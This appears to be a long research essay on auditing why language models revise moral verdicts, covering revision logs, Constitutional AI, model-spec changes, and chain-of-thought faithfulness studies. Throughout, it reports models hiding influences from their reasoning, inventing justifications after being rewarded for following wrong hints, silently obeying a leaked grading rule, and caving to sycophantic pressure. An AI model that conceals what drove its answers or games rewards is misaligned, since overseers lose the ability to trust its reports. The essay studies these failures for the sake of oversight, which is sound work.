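To detect an optimization artifact, an auditor needs to know how many training examples favored each side, what instructions the model had when it wrote those examples, and how the judge scored the answers. Some of this is very hard to recover later, especially instructions that developers remove before training, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

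The test results should include at least one placebo run, a training run that matches the real one in everything except the reason under test. Without it, the log entry contains a change and an argument but no evidence that the argument produced the change.

Finally, the entry should name whoever approved the revision. In a revision loop, one model may supply the argument, judge the answers and recommend the new version, so apparent agreement among several reviewers may come from a single model.

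### Storing beliefs with their justifications

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores each belief of a reasoning program together with the belief's justification. Suppose that such a program holds three beliefs:

1. Teenagers confide less in parents who read their messages in secret.
2. Reading messages in secret damages the trust on which a parent's influence depends.
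3. Parents should not read a teenager's messages in secret.

Belief 1 is a premise taken from a survey. It justifies belief 2, which justifies belief 3. If the survey turns out to be faulty and the user withdraws belief 1, belief 2 loses its only justification, so the program withdraws it, and then withdraws belief 3 for the same reason. The program no longer holds that secret reading is wrong, but it does not conclude that secret reading is acceptable.

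Belief 3 would stay if it had a second justification, such as the friends' confidences contained in the messages. The system also keeps the justifications of withdrawn beliefs, so a better survey that restored belief 1 would bring back the other two. A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. The program might hold belief 3 only while it does not believe the child is in danger.

When two beliefs contradict each other, the system can trace both back to the assumptions behind them. It then has to give up one assumption, and the record of justifications does not determine which.

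This design follows the foundations approach, in which an agent should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. In the rival coherence approach, the origin of a belief does not matter as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs.

Truth maintenance systems are a useful precedent for a revision log, but Doyle designed them so that the stored justification keeps the belief in place. A language model's views depend on its weights, so deleting a log entry would not change them. If a premise in the log turns out to be false, the developers can only find the entries that relied on it and retest those views, and perhaps show the model the refutation to see whether its verdicts still depend on the argument.

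### Whether the critiques mattered in Constitutional AI

The 2022 method Constitutional AI produced something like a log as a by-product. Bai and colleagues took a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking.

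A program picked one of 16 principles at random for each critique and revision. Four rounds for each of 182,831 prompts yielded about 731,000 critique-revision pairs. Each pair resembles a log entry, with an earlier answer, an objection to it and a later answer. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the prompts and revised answers but not the critiques, so a critique could affect the trained model only through the revisions.

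To find out whether the critiques were necessary, Bai and colleagues skipped them and told the model to revise its answer directly. They scored both kinds of revision with another model that had learned to rate harmlessness:

| Size of the revising model | Effect of writing a critique first |
|---|---|
| Small | Revisions generally scored as more harmless |
| Large | No noticeable difference, though critiqued revisions were always slightly ahead |

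They also read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Even so, its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

The large models improved nearly as much without a critique, probably because the instruction to remove harmful content was enough. An auditor who read only the pairs of critiques and revisions would naturally take each critique as the cause of the revision after it, and for these models would usually be wrong. The critique helped the small models, but it is unclear whether its content mattered or whether they just benefited from writing more text before they revised. Giving the models a critique of some other answer could have tested this.

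The experiment compared only average scores, so some individual revisions may well have depended on their critiques. A large model may also have considered the neighbor's privacy without writing about it, in which case the critique named the right consideration but was unnecessary. And the scores measured harmlessness, which is different from a verdict on a moral question. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their main experiments because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but the results give some reason to doubt this for large models.

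*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that connects the written evaluation to the revision more tightly. A model rates its own draft from 1 to 5 on each of several principles, and a program asks for a critique and revision only if some rating is below 3. A low rating therefore causes the model to revise, but what caused the low rating is still unknown. The method also reuses the drafts and revisions as training data, so saving the ratings with them would be easy.

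### How developers explain changes to their rules

Some AI companies publish the rules they want their models to follow and document changes to those rules in varying detail. For products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises transparency about "the important rules and reasons" behind the models' behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group from across the company approves the final updates. It also argues that publishing rules constrains change, because any change then has to be explicit.

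The reasons given for particular changes tend to be short. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company created a separate top level of authority in September 2025 for the rules that nobody can override, to make clear which rules these were. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18, saying that teenagers benefit from clearer boundaries and more real-world support. The note for August 2026 lists a clarification about false premises and a new section on the model's capabilities and limits, but gives no reason for either. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it would not write a blog post about every update, though it keeps successive versions public.

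A larger revision on October 29, 2026 did get its own post, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and care, because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also changed some default behaviors and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) worked from a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions. He found many passages that OpenAI had moved or reworded piecemeal, and judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Such a comparison lets outsiders see what changed, but they have to guess at many of the reasons, because the reason for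 the reorganization does not explain every changed line.

Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), one of the main reasons was that Claude had trouble applying the old guidelines to new situations. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning based on principles, and reports that the company uses the new document directly in training. Claude's trouble with new situations is a good reason to rewrite the document, but it concerns how well the model applied the rules, not whether any particular rule was morally right.

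The best precedent for recording rejected alternatives is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their rankings. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. For example, many participants wanted more tailored political content, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of large-scale, targeted political persuasion. Because OpenAI gave this reason, readers who disagree with the decision can dispute the reasoning behind it.

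The same project shows why a log should also describe how developers selected a change. In one procedure, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed edits to the Spec, and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants' rankings. The model had read the participants' explanations, so an edit could come with a sensible moral argument. But the model selected edits for increasing agreement, so it would also have kept an edit with a bad argument if the effect on the rankings was the same.

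All of these documents describe changes in what a company wants from its models, not moral revisions in the models themselves. OpenAI tries to keep its Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and it acknowledges that training can lag behind the document. It also warns that a model can learn to give the right outputs for unintended reasons. A revision log would therefore have to connect each rule change to measurements of the model's verdicts before and after training.

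### A worked entry

The following log entry is invented. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on cases about broken promises, and afterward it is much more willing to call breaking a promise permissible.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Was it permissible to break this promise? (1,000 different cases, one answer each) |
| Earlier view | Permissible in 35% of cases, ± 3 points |
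| Later view | Permissible in 62% of cases, ± 3 points |
| Argument | Promises bind because other people rely on them. In many of these cases, nobody relies on the promise any longer. Breaking it is then permissible. |
| Alternatives rejected | Promises bind even when nobody relies on them (reviewers found this too strict). The person who made the promise must first ask to be released (reviewers found this impractical in most of the cases). |
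| Data and reward | Fine-tuning on 4,000 example answers, 70% of which call the act permissible. No reward model. |
| Placebo run | Same cases and verdicts, with the argument replaced by irrelevant text of equal length: permissible in 58% of cases, ± 3 points |
| Approval | Two members of the training team |

The rate rose by 27 points, from 35 to 62. It rose by 23 points, from 35 to 58, in the placebo run, which did not contain the argument. If the effects are additive, the argument accounts for at most 4 of the 27 points, or about 15 percent of the change. The rest probably came from the surplus of permissive verdicts or from some other feature that the two runs shared.

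Even the 4-point difference is uncertain. Its margin of error is about 4.3 points, so the argument may have contributed nothing, or as much as 8 points. This margin reflects only the limited number of cases. Random variation between training runs would widen it, and the developers would have to repeat both runs with different seeds to find out by how much.

The effects add up if the argument moves the rate by the same amount with and without the other features of the training. To check this, the developers need a fourth measurement, from a run that includes the argument but balances the verdicts and removes any other suspected cause. If the effects add up, the rate in this run should be about 35 + 4 = 39 percent.

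Suppose it is 57 percent instead. The argument alone then produces 22 points and the other features alone produce 23, but together they produce only 27. This partial overdetermination could arise if both tend to change the verdict on the same cases, since a case can go from "wrong" to "permissible" only once. The argument's share is now 4 points if we add it last and 22 if we add it first. The Shapley value from game theory averages over the two orders and gives the argument 13 points and the other features 14, though it is only a convention for dividing credit.

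The fourth run could also come out at 35 percent. In that case, the argument has no effect by itself and adds 4 points only when the other features are present, so it would be wrong to credit those points to the argument alone. Perhaps the model needs many permissive examples before it applies the point about reliance to new cases.

### Objections

The most basic objection to a log is that it records the arguments given for revisions, while an audit is supposed to find their causes. The argument in an entry may be a rationalization, written to justify a verdict that something else caused. A log full of rationalizations could be worse than no log, because it would make the revisions look better supported than they are.

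The best reply is that an entry also contains interventions and their results. In the invented entry, the argument about reliance sounds plausible, but the placebo run shows that most of the change would have happened without it. The written argument is still useful because the auditor can learn from it what to remove. This reply fails for entries without tests, which may be common because every placebo run requires retraining the model.

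If a revision needs a good log entry to win approval, developers will learn to write entries that reviewers like, and so will models if approval affects their reward. Training against a judge is known to change a model's style in this way. Bai and colleagues found that a model they trained for too long added stock phrases to its answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for."

A newer training method has a related problem. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write a draft, a critique and a final answer, which leaves what they call an auditable trace. They chose the initial training examples so that two-thirds revised the draft, and they later rewarded the model when a judge preferred its revision to its draft. A model could earn that reward by writing worse drafts, so they also compared its drafts with those of the original model.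 This comparison protects draft quality but does not test whether the critiques explain the revisions.

The best reply to the worry about incentives is to base approval on the parts of an entry that good writing cannot improve. Developers could write down the argument before they run the tests, keep approval decisions out of the reward, and have a separate team design the placebo run. Even then, a careless or self-interested team could use placebo text that differs from the real text in tone as well as content, and the argument would get credit for the effect of the tone. The log should therefore include the placebo text, so that a later auditor can read it and repeat the run with better placebo text.

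## Whether a model's written reasoning shows why it decided

The model's chain of thought is the easiest place to find a stated reason to record in a revision log. Because it comes before the answer, it can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reports the factors that determined the answer. Most tests of faithfulness use multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A few use moral dilemmas, but these examine single verdicts and do not track a moral view through retraining.

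### Two ways to test faithfulness

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, adding a hint the second time, for example that a Stanford professor favors answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In an edit test, they change the reasoning and have the model answer from the changed version. The rationale, according to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), is that if the answer depends on a step in the reasoning, changing that step should change the answer predictably.

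These tests can give opposite results for the same answer. Suppose a parent asks whether it is acceptable to read a teenager's messages and mentions having already read them. The model writes about the dangers teenagers face online and approves. When researchers replace the passage about danger with one about trust, the model disapproves, so it passes the edit test. When they delete the parent's confession instead, the model also disapproves, although its reasoning never mentioned the confession, so it fails the hint test. The confession led the model to write about danger, which in turn led it to approve. An auditor who ran only the edit test would attribute the approval to a legitimate concern about danger and miss the sycophancy.

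As *Measuring AI Reasoning* points out, a chain of thought can also be faithful but wrong, so a model that passed both tests might have accurately reported a bad argument.

### What the hint studies found

Recent hint tests follow the pattern of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) used the same six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs on 12 open-weight models. Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer.

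| Study | Answers counted | Share in which the reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only those that the hint changed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%, DeepSeek R1 39% |
| Young | Only those that the hint changed | 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model |
| Mehta | All answers to questions with a hint | 20.7% overall, 2.0% to 57.1% depending on the model |

Anthropic found that the unfaithful chains of thought were on average much longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hints for brevity. Some hints were ones a user would especially want to know about, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude mentioned these hints 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent.

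Mehta's low figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it does not mean that models concealed four out of five influences. Leaving out a hint that had no effect is not unfaithful. In one such trial, a model correctly explained what GDP stands for and did not mention a tag that marked a different answer as verified.

A model's faithfulness score also depends on the hints and the grader. DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint 39 percent of the time in Anthropic's test and 74.8 percent in Young's. Part of the difference may come from different rules for what counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that expressed the user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance.

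In Young's study, the models were least likely to mention a hint when it was an earlier answer attributed to the model itself (35.5 percent) or the user's opinion (53.9 percent). Both influences are common in conversations about morality. A model may defend a verdict because it gave the same one earlier, or because the user seems to want it, and then present only arguments about the case. A keyword search also found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are summaries and leave out a lot. Either way, auditors can't rely on the final answer alone to show what influenced it.

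An auditor who tells a model to report all influences on its answer may get false reports. When Mehta instructed models to look for hints and report them, the models mentioned the hint in every trial of the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 68.2 percent of 220 trials that contained none. In a smaller experiment, the instruction raised the share of answers that followed the wrong hint from 29.5 to 53.2 percent, perhaps because it drew more attention to the hint. A model asked to log every consideration behind a moral verdict could likewise list many that had no influence.

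Mehta also asked the models afterward whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes in 99.4 percent of the baseline trials. He calls their earlier silence about the hints deliberate omission. But he concedes that models may say yes because the question suggests it, and the false reports of hints make this quite likely.

### Newer models

A replication from August 2026 tested thirty models, including ten Claude models, with the same six kinds of hint. Anthropic had reported that some of its recent models hardly used such hints anymore, which would have made the test uninformative. In the replication, newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than older ones, but all of them still followed some.

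All thirty models were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of the gap arose because models occasionally found the correct answer by themselves on a second try, and excluding those questions reduced the median to 19 points. Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

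One possible explanation is that a model can more easily leave a hint out of its reasoning when the hint points to a correct answer, because good arguments are easier to find for a correct answer than for a wrong one. If so, a model's written reasoning may often be unfaithful on moral questions. Many dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, and a model could find some for whichever side the hint favored. This is a conjecture, since the questions in these tests had answer keys.

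One of the replication's transcripts concerns medical ethics. A nearly blind 87-year-old woman, who is alert and shows no sign of depression, refuses insulin and understands that she will die. The options include letting her refuse and asking a court to appoint a guardian. The researchers added code that looked like a leaked grading rule and marked the guardian as the correct answer. DeepSeek R1's chain of thought repeatedly argued for respecting her refusal, but it also mentioned the code several times and considered going along with it "for the sake of the exercise." It ended in favor of respecting her refusal, yet the model then chose the guardian. The answer explained that an independent assessment would protect an isolated patient facing an irreversible decision, and did not mention the code. Someone who read only the answer would find a respectable moral argument. Even with the full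 text, two AI graders disagreed about whether the reasoning was faithful.

Several developers, including OpenAI and, for its newer models, Anthropic, now show users only a summary of the chain of thought. If a summary does not mention an influence, outsiders cannot tell whether the reasoning or the summary left it out. They also cannot run edit tests, because they cannot insert changed reasoning into a model whose original reasoning is hidden. Auditing such a model's reasons therefore requires the developer's cooperation.

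### Swapping the reasoning in moral dilemmas

*MoReBench* includes an edit test that reuses the experts' opposing arguments about 30 dilemmas. The researchers recorded which of two actions a model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's and let the model choose again. They repeated this five times for each of three models. Depending on the model, 1.3 to 9.6 percent of choices changed when the expert's reasoning favored the action the model had already chosen, and 80.7 to 92.3 percent changed when it favored the other action.

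This effect is very large, which makes it hard to argue that the chain of thought has no influence on the verdict. *MoReBench* concludes that chains of thought are likely faithful in this setting, but the experiment shows only that a model's verdict usually follows the text that replaces its reasoning. The experts' texts argued for a particular action, and a model could have adopted the recommendation without relying on the argument. A placebo text with the same recommendation and tone but irrelevant premises could show whether the argument affected the verdict.

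The swap also does not test what made the model write its original reasoning, so in the example of the teenager's messages, it would not detect the parent's confession.

*MoReBench* elsewhere describes chains of thought as "moderately faithful," but bases this on a different measurement. Across 14 models, quality scores for reasoning and answers correlated moderately (*r* = 0.47, *p* = 0.08), and only after an adjustment for length. A model could score well on both without its reasoning having produced its answers.

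### Verdicts with and without reasoning

Another approach is to remove the reasoning altogether. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models in two modes. In thinking mode the model wrote a chain of thought before answering, and in instant mode it wrote little or none. The weights stayed the same. Each model answered three times per scenario in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts:

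| Model | Scenarios on which the verdict changed | Scenarios on which the named ethical theory changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

The last column refers to the theory the model named as the basis for its verdict, such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences. For every model, thinking changed the named theory more often than the verdict. Some of these changes are probably noise, since a model's three answers to the same scenario in the same mode named different theories in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. It would clearly be a mistake to record a moral revision whenever a model cites a new principle, because its verdict may be the same as before.

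The model had to give its verdict first and a few sentences of reasoning later. In instant mode, therefore, the written reasoning could not have produced the verdict. The model may still have processed the same considerations internally.

The small number of changed verdicts suggests that models rarely need a chain of thought to reach a moral verdict, at least on short scenarios like these. Many of the scenarios were variants of famous thought experiments, and the usual answers were probably in the models' training data. Claude's reasoning also averaged only 33 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 2,639 for Qwen, so Claude's verdicts may have been stable partly because it hardly reasoned in either mode.

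Thinking did make some difference where the verdicts were less settled. On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed in instant mode, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 out of 10 to 6.7 in thinking mode. Madur warns that this result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Some scenarios came in sets of three that differed only in details such as a person's nationality or age. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten such sets in instant mode and on one of ten in thinking mode. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each improved from two to one.

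Models usually reach the same verdict without their written reasoning, yet inserting the opposite reasoning reverses most of their choices. Overdetermination can explain both results. A model's initial tendency and its own chain of thought normally favor the same verdict, and either may be enough to produce it. Deleting the chain of thought leaves the initial tendency in place, whereas inserting an opposing argument creates a conflict between the two, and in *MoReBench* the models usually followed the inserted argument. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models and dilemmas. If it is correct, an auditor who only deletes the reasoning will underestimate how much it can matter, and one who only swaps it will overestimate how much it mattered in the original answer.

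### Reasons or rhetoric

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that models have learned to imitate the language of mature moral reasoning without doing the reasoning, which they call "moral ventriloquism." They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. AI graders assigned each explanation to one of the six stages of moral development described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At the lowest stages people reason from punishment and self-interest, at the middle stages from social expectations and rules, and at the highest from abstract principles.

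The graders placed 86 percent of the models' responses in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 percent of human responses. About half of human responses are at stage 4, where people appeal to rules and social order. Each model's stage also varied very little across dilemmas, while people tend to reason at different stages about different problems. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

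This is good evidence that models have a fixed style for moral explanations, but weaker evidence that the stated reasons are not the real ones. A model that learned ethics largely from books and articles would write in terms of principles, and those principles might still determine its verdicts. The main problem for an auditor is that if nearly every explanation appeals to dignity or universal rights, such an appeal does little to explain why the model reached this verdict and not the opposite one.

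Kasat and colleagues also report a more direct sign of rhetoric. Explanations and choices matched fairly well overall, but some models gave high-stage explanations for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. The gap was largest in medium-sized models and smallest in large models trained for reasoning. This is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, not their choices, and someone at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug. A better way to show a mismatch would be to change the facts that matter under a model's stated principle and check whether its verdict changes accordingly. If a model's stated reason for allowing the theft is that a life is at stake, its verdict should change when the illness is trivial.

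### How people explain their own judgments

People also give unfaithful explanations. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that did not exist.

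Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often do not observe the causes of their judgments, so they work out what would plausibly cause such a judgment and report that. Their reports are accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Something similar may be true of language models, which have learned from text what people consider a plausible reason. In the Earl Grey dilemma, the girlfriend's autonomy is a much more plausible reason to blame the man than the sentence in which he denies doing anything wrong, even if that sentence changed the verdict.

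An experiment by Bem and McConnell is especially relevant to moral revisions. They had people write essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had chosen freely to write the essay tended to move toward its position. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they said their opinion had been the same. They had not noticed the change, and people who don't know their opinion has changed cannot give a correct reason for it. A retrained model has no record of its earlier verdicts unless someone supplies it, so developers should measure its view before training rather than ask the new checkpoint what it used to think.

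Stated reasons may be particularly poor evidence of why someone made a moral judgment. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues that moral reasoning usually does not cause moral judgment, and that people construct it after reaching a verdict. On this view, a person's moral arguments matter mostly when they affect someone else's judgment.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) shows how easily people can defend a moral view they do not hold. The researchers asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements, for instance that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. They then used a hidden paper slip to reverse two of the statements, changing "forbidden" to "permitted" but leaving the rating the same. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69 percent of participants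 accepted at least one reversed statement as their own opinion, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answer.

The experiment shows that a coherent, sincere moral argument is weak evidence of what produced the view it defends. People may still have had reasons for their original ratings. Those with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice the change, although even at the extremes of the scale, 31.4 percent of the reversals went unnoticed.

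### Choice blindness in AI judges

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied this method to the comparisons of answers used to set rewards in AI training. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. On some trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice the switch in 91 percent of 200 such trials. Most comparisons involved unfamiliar text, so the participants had less at stake than people defending their own moral opinions.

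Wu then told fifteen language models, in a calm tone, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted at most 1.5 percent of these swaps, and the other six accepted between 4.1 and 33 percent. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had called a response unhelpful and repetitive, but after the swap it praised the same response as focused and clear.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the models could reread their earlier answers, which were still in context. Wu tested this by having the models first give only their choice, with no reasoning. DeepSeek R1 then accepted 51.7 percent of the swaps, up from 1.5 percent, and three other models also did significantly worse. But six models still caught nearly all the swaps, probably by rereading the two responses and comparing them with the recorded choice. So some models resist false information about their own preferences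 quite well, at least when the evidence is in their context.

The models were much worse at resisting pressure to change their choices than at detecting false reports of them, so these are evidently different abilities. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind, the median model gave in 91.4 percent of the time.

A revision log should therefore contain the reasoning a judge wrote when it made each choice. If developers later give the judge only a label and ask for an explanation, it may produce a fluent defense of a preference it never had.

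### When a task needs the reasoning

A common objection to the hint studies is that they test models on questions that don't require written reasoning. A model can switch to answer A because of a hint without needing to mention it. Anthropic noted that its questions were too easy to require a chain of thought, and that a harder task might force the model to write out its real reasoning.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. If a task takes more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them again, so a reader can see part of the actual computation. This makes the text monitorable, meaning that a reader can detect the behavior of interest from it, even if it leaves out some influences. The evaluation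 organization METR tested the idea in 2025 by making hints harder to use, so that a model had to work through several steps to get an answer from them. The models then nearly always wrote out enough of this work to reveal that they were using the hint.

This helps a reasons audit only if moral verdicts require such reasoning. Short dilemmas mostly seem not to. The models in Madur's study gave the same verdict with little or no reasoning on 91 to 99 percent of the scenarios. Other moral tasks are more demanding, such as comparing a new verdict with twenty earlier ones to find an inconsistency, or working out how many patients would survive under each of several plans for sharing ventilators. An auditor can check whether a revised verdict required reasoning by running the model without a chain of thought. If the model no longer reaches that verdict, the reasoning was probably needed and is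 worth reading closely.

Even the reasoning a model needs to write down may leave out its moral judgments. To compare the plans for the ventilators, the model may have to write down the expected number of survivors, but it can leave out how much weight it gives to a patient's age, and why. Training could change that weight so that the model recommends a different plan, while the written calculations look the same.

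The hint in a hint test is part of the model's context, so the model can at least mention it. But training changes a moral view by adjusting the model's weights, which the model cannot read as text. Even a model that perfectly reported every influence in its context could still be unable to say why its view differed from the previous checkpoint's.

### How training on outputs changes the reasoning

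Developers can try to keep the chain of thought faithful by rewarding or penalizing only the final answer, so that the model gains nothing directly from writing reasoning that looks good. This alone does not make the reasoning faithful. Anthropic rewarded Claude for solving difficult mathematics and coding problems, in the hope that it would come to rely more on its chain of thought. On two sets of questions, the faithfulness rate at first rose by 63 and 41 percent relative to its starting level, then leveled off at absolute rates of 28 and 20 percent.

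In another of its experiments, models were rewarded for choosing a wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. They learned to choose the hinted answer more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 percent of their chains of thought. Often they made up a justification instead. For example, when asked what raises the risk of cancer, a model might argue at length that fish does. A feature of the reward could likewise cause a model to revise a moral verdict, while the model gives a plausible argument for the new one.

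*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) explains how training against a judge that sees only a model's answers can still distort the model's reasoning. One way is through generalization, since the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers. If training makes the answers sound more acceptable, the reasoning may start to as well.

The other way follows from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Let *x* be the question, *z* the chain of thought, *y* the answer and *R*(*y*) the reward, which depends only on the answer. In a standard form of the method, the average change in the weights is proportional to

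E[*R*(*y*) · (∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*) + ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*))]

Here ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make a piece of text more probable. The first term makes chains of thought that led to well-rewarded answers more probable, even though *R* does not depend on *z*. The second term makes the answers themselves more probable. If acceptable-sounding reasoning tends to lead to acceptable-sounding answers, training will reinforce both.

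Suppose a judge sees only a model's final answers about reading a teenager's messages, and gives higher scores to those that mention the teenager's privacy, whatever their verdict. A model that writes about privacy in its chain of thought is more likely to mention it in its answer, so training makes such reasoning more common. Writing about privacy may also make the model more likely to disapprove of reading the messages. An auditor who compared checkpoints from before and after training would find a new consideration in the reasoning and a new verdict that fits it, as they would if reasons had driven the change.

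Drori and colleagues tested two remedies. The first uses separate models to write the reasoning and the answer, so that habits learned in one do not carry over to the other. The second applies the judge's reward only to the answer, which removes the reward's contribution to the first term in the formula. Both can make the reasoning more informative than ordinary training would, but they have to be in place before the revision.

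An auditor who arrives later can still delete the passages about privacy and have the new checkpoint answer again. If the checkpoint still disapproves, the passages were probably not needed for the verdict. If it goes back to approving, the passages affected the verdict, but they may be there only because the judge rewarded mentions of privacy.

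## Experiments on what moves a model's moral verdict

Researchers can investigate a model's reasons without relying on its own explanations. They change one part of the input, keep the weights fixed, and see whether the verdict changes. A model that responds to reasons should revise its verdict when it reads a good new argument, but not when it reads a bad argument, an expert's unsupported opinion, or the same story in different words. These experiments apply the counterfactual condition to the prompt, where removing a suspected cause takes almost no effort.

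Most experiments so far test only whether models keep their verdicts when they should. A model that never changed a verdict would pass all of these tests, so an audit also needs to test whether models change their verdicts when they should.

### Rewording and retelling

To find out which edits change a verdict, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had an AI model rewrite their Reddit dilemmas in eleven ways. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewrites and judged that all kept the central conflict. The researchers also varied the instructions, such as by asking for the explanation before the verdict.

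| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence | 7.5% |
| Adding a sentence meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Retelling in the first person, without the forum's vocabulary | 21.3% |
| Retelling in the third person | 27.3% |
| Asking for the explanation first | 22.8% |

The small edits may have had a modest effect, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat them as harmless because the models gave differing verdicts on 8.3 percent of dilemmas even when the text stayed the same. That figure counts every dilemma on which three runs were not unanimous, but the researchers ran each edited version only once and compared the result with the majority verdict. One more run of the original text would have differed from the majority less often, perhaps half as often.

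The sentences meant to shift blame are harder to interpret. When the narrator added that other people had criticized his behavior, blame of the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. As van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge, this may be a reasonable response to new information. The same is true when a narrator admits to having reacted this way before. Such an experiment can show that a sentence moved the verdict, but someone still has to decide whether it was morally relevant.

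Only 8.9 percent of verdicts that blamed the other person changed, compared with 54 percent of verdicts that no one was at fault. Most models initially judged that no one was at fault in the Earl Grey dilemma, so their verdicts on it were already likely to change.

Models that reason at length were not clearly more stable. Their verdicts changed 19.4 percent of the time when only the instructions changed. Their verdicts were also less consistent on dilemmas where they kept rechecking their conclusions, probably because hard dilemmas cause both the rechecking and the inconsistency.

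Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", altered models' responses.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When the researchers added morally irrelevant noise to vignettes, eight models listed a different number of moral features, but the features' meaning stayed largely the same. The two findings are compatible, because a model could notice the same considerations in both versions of a story and weigh them differently.

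### Endorsement without an argument

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models distinguish between pressure toward a right answer and pressure toward a wrong one. They asked nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. The strongest model was GPT-4o. They then repeated each question with a note claiming, without any argument, that experts or most respondents favored a particular option.

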